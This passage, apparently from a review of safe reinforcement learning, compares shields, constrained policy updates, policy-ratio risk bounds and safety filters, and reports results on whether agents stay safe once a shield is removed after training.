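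Conformal prediction uses past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. The designer runs a predictor on data it wasn't trained on and records the size of each error. If 70 percent of the errors are below 2 feet per second, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 2 feet per second, and it should contain the true value about 70 percent of the time. The errors can have any distribution, but new cases must come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

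The shield predicts the next airspeed with a linear formula and repeats the prediction for six steps, or 0.6 seconds. For each throttle setting within reach, it computes the lowest robustness score that the intervals allow. It applies a setting that keeps this score positive. If none does, it applies the setting with the highest score.

Beirami and Islam compared this shield with an unshielded PPO agent and with a "rule-based" shield, which only limits how fast the throttle can change. They trained the agent once under nominal conditions and ran each controller 20 times in every test. Disturbances grew and the specification became stricter from the mild test to the strong one. The strong test combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle cap, noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed, and allowed at most 2 percent error over the last 5 seconds.

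| Test | PPO alone | Rule-based shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| nominal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mild stress | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| moderate stress | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| strong stress | 60% | 75% | 95% |

Under strong stress, PPO alone satisfied the specification in 12 of 20 runs, the rule-based shield in 15 and the conformal shield in 19. Both shields had an average robustness of 0.017 in these runs, so the average again does not reflect their difference in reliability. The more cautious controllers also took longer to settle at a new speed. When the target dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second under nominal conditions, the airspeed settled in 2.3 seconds with PPO alone, 4.7 with the rule-based shield and 6.3 with the conformal shield.

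The 95 percent success rate was measured, and the statistical guarantee does not ensure it. The guarantee applies to the error of a single prediction, and the published setting allows up to 30 percent of the intervals to miss the true value. If 30 percent missed independently, all six intervals in a look-ahead would be correct only about 12 percent of the time. The recorded errors also come from nominal runs of the unshielded agent. Wider intervals can extend the guarantee to changed conditions, but only if the designer can bound the change, and the published procedure makes this widening optional.

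The two shields also cover different spans of time. A look-ahead of 0.6 seconds is too short to show whether a slow engine will reach the required speed by the start of the final 10 seconds. The barrier of Yüksel and colleagues covers the whole time to the deadline, but it needs a reliable estimate of travel time.

### Giving the reward less to balance

Neither shield requires its specification to be in the reward. Beirami and Islam reward accurate speed and smooth throttle changes, but they also give a bonus for staying within 5 percent of the target, which is the same band their nominal specification uses. If the shield really enforces a requirement, the designer no longer has to find a penalty large enough to deter violations.

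A designer can also move safety out of the reward and into constraints on the policy. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) does this using the three classes of requirements from HPRS, the ranked reward described earlier. Each safety requirement has a cost of 1 when violated, and the designer sets a limit on the expected cost. Only the target and comfort requirements remain in the potential, where comfort still counts in proportion to progress towards the target.

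One weakness of HPRS is that its base reward can favour a car that crashes in 10 percent of its runs over a safer one that finishes less often. A 5 percent limit on crashes rules out the first car, however much reward it earns. But Berducci and Grosu discount the cost over time, so late violations count for little. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that crashes at step 300 in every run has an expected cost of about 0.049, which meets the limit.

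A limit on the expected cost doesn't block any particular action, so Berducci and Grosu add a check on each policy update. Before a new policy runs, they estimate its cost from runs of the old policy, giving more weight to runs that the new policy would produce more often. They accept the new policy only if they are 95 percent confident that its cost is no higher than the old one's. That confidence level applies to each update separately, and the check doesn't cover the first policy, so training can start unsafely.

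On a simple cart-pole task with a well-chosen learning rate, the agent with checked policy updates learned more slowly than the one with ordinary updates. With a learning rate ten times higher, the ordinary agent's safety cost fluctuated widely, while the agent with checked updates kept improving. Berducci and Grosu tested the reward and the update check separately, so their experiments don't show whether moving safety into constraints makes the shaped reward work better.

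### Trading a bound on risk for speed

Designers who already have a fairly safe policy can limit how far a new one may depart from it. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, a method whose name stands for Safe Policy Ratio, first run the safe policy many times to bound its probability of violating the specification. They then let the agent learn a faster policy, on condition that it never makes any action more than α times as likely as the safe policy does. (This α is unrelated to the one in the barrier condition.)

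Each step can then make a run at most α times as likely, so a run of T steps is at most αᵀ times as likely as before. This also holds for the runs that violate the specification, which gives

ε_task = ε_base × αᵀ

where ε_base bounds the violation probability of the safe policy and ε_task that of the new one. The method needs no model of the environment. It can also cover deadlines, since a run that arrives late is simply another violation.

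To stay within the limit, an algorithm called Projected PPO replaces the learned policy at every step with the closest policy that the ratio allows. The agent follows only this replacement, both during and after training.

The test task was to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. The safe policy's bound, calculated from about 10,000 runs, was 0.009. With α = 1.12, the bound rose to 0.1 and successful episodes became 2.1 percent shorter. With α = 1.25, the bound reached 1, which guarantees nothing. The bound is very cautious, since an upper limit calculated from 1,000 test runs of the new policies stayed at about 0.025 over the same range.

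Long tasks are a bigger obstacle, because the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the bound to stay within ten times the original risk over 200 steps, the ratio can be at most about 1.012. Cloete and colleagues kept their episodes short by letting the agent act a tenth as often as usual.

They also tested policies trained without the ratio and restricted only afterwards. At α = 100, a value far too large to give a useful guarantee, such a policy went through the hazard on average. The policy trained with the restriction avoided the hazard and still finished 14.3 percent sooner than the safe policy.

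### When corrections get in the way of learning

A shield can stay on permanently without reducing performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, consider a perfect safety filter, a shield that changes an action only if it would take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. Every safe policy passes through this filter unchanged, so the agent can still learn the best one. They prove that the best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, gets as much reward as the best safe policy.

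The proof assumes that such a filter exists and doesn't change, and that training starts in a safe state. A filter could enforce deadlines only if the state included the time left. In two simulated driving tasks, Oh and colleagues checked each action by simulating whether the car could still stop safely afterward. The filtered agents had no violations in five training runs per task and earned at least as much reward as unfiltered agents. A filter based on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations.

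The theorem describes the best policy but not how easily an agent finds it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies shields that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second and the best speed is 0.6. The shield changes proposals of 1.5, 2 and 5 to 1, so they all earn the same reward. An agent that proposes 2 gets no extra reward for proposing slightly less, so it may never reach 0.6. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

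A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action. In experiments with A2C, an actor-critic method, the penalty clearly helped to balance a pendulum and a quadrotor, where the best actions are usually safe ones. It helped slightly with a building's heating and slightly hurt a navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles. Even on the pendulum, a large penalty weight could severely harm performance. The designer therefore again has to weigh safety against the task in one reward, which the shield was meant to avoid.

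### Removing the shield after training

A shield may still be needed after the agent has learned an optimal policy, because a policy can be optimal with the shield and still propose unsafe actions, as long as the shield replaces them with good ones. Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that the shield has to stay on, whereas *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says designers can discard it once the agent has learned an optimal policy.

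In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in a navigation task with obstacles. They trained agents with a barrier-function filter, with a penalty for proposing actions that break the barrier condition, with both, or with neither. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| neither | | 51.4% |
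| penalty only | | 91.9% |
| filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter performed almost perfectly while the filter was on, but after its removal performed worse than the agent trained without one. This is probably because the filter prevented the collisions from which the unprotected agent learned to keep its distance.

The penalty removed most of this dependence. But with the filter off, training with both the filter and the penalty was less than one percentage point better than training with the penalty alone. With random disturbances, the gap was larger, at 91.7 percent with both and 87.6 percent with the penalty alone. The filter's clearer benefits were faster learning and safety during training. The penalty had a weight of 100, compared with 20 for progress and 1 for reaching the goal, and the results don't show how much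 success depends on these weights.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies with both the filter and the barrier terms, then ran them on a real humanoid robot without the filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. A policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled on those stairs. Yang and colleagues don't report how many attempts succeeded.

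Other recent methods are designed to rely on the shield. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. In *FAITH* (2026), performance fell when training left out the filter's effect on the agent's actions.

A permanent shield has to be updated when the system it protects changes. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) changed the mass and braking force of a simulated system without updating its shield. Collisions occurred mainly when the system was heavy or braked weakly. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions but also affected the agent's task performance, which retraining improved in some of the changed conditions.

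Removing the shield would have a greater effect on timed tasks. The agent of Yüksel and colleagues gets no reward for visiting a charger and relies on the shield to take it there, so without the shield it would have no incentive to go. To make it recharge by itself, a designer would have to put the deadline back into the reward and let the agent observe how much time is left.
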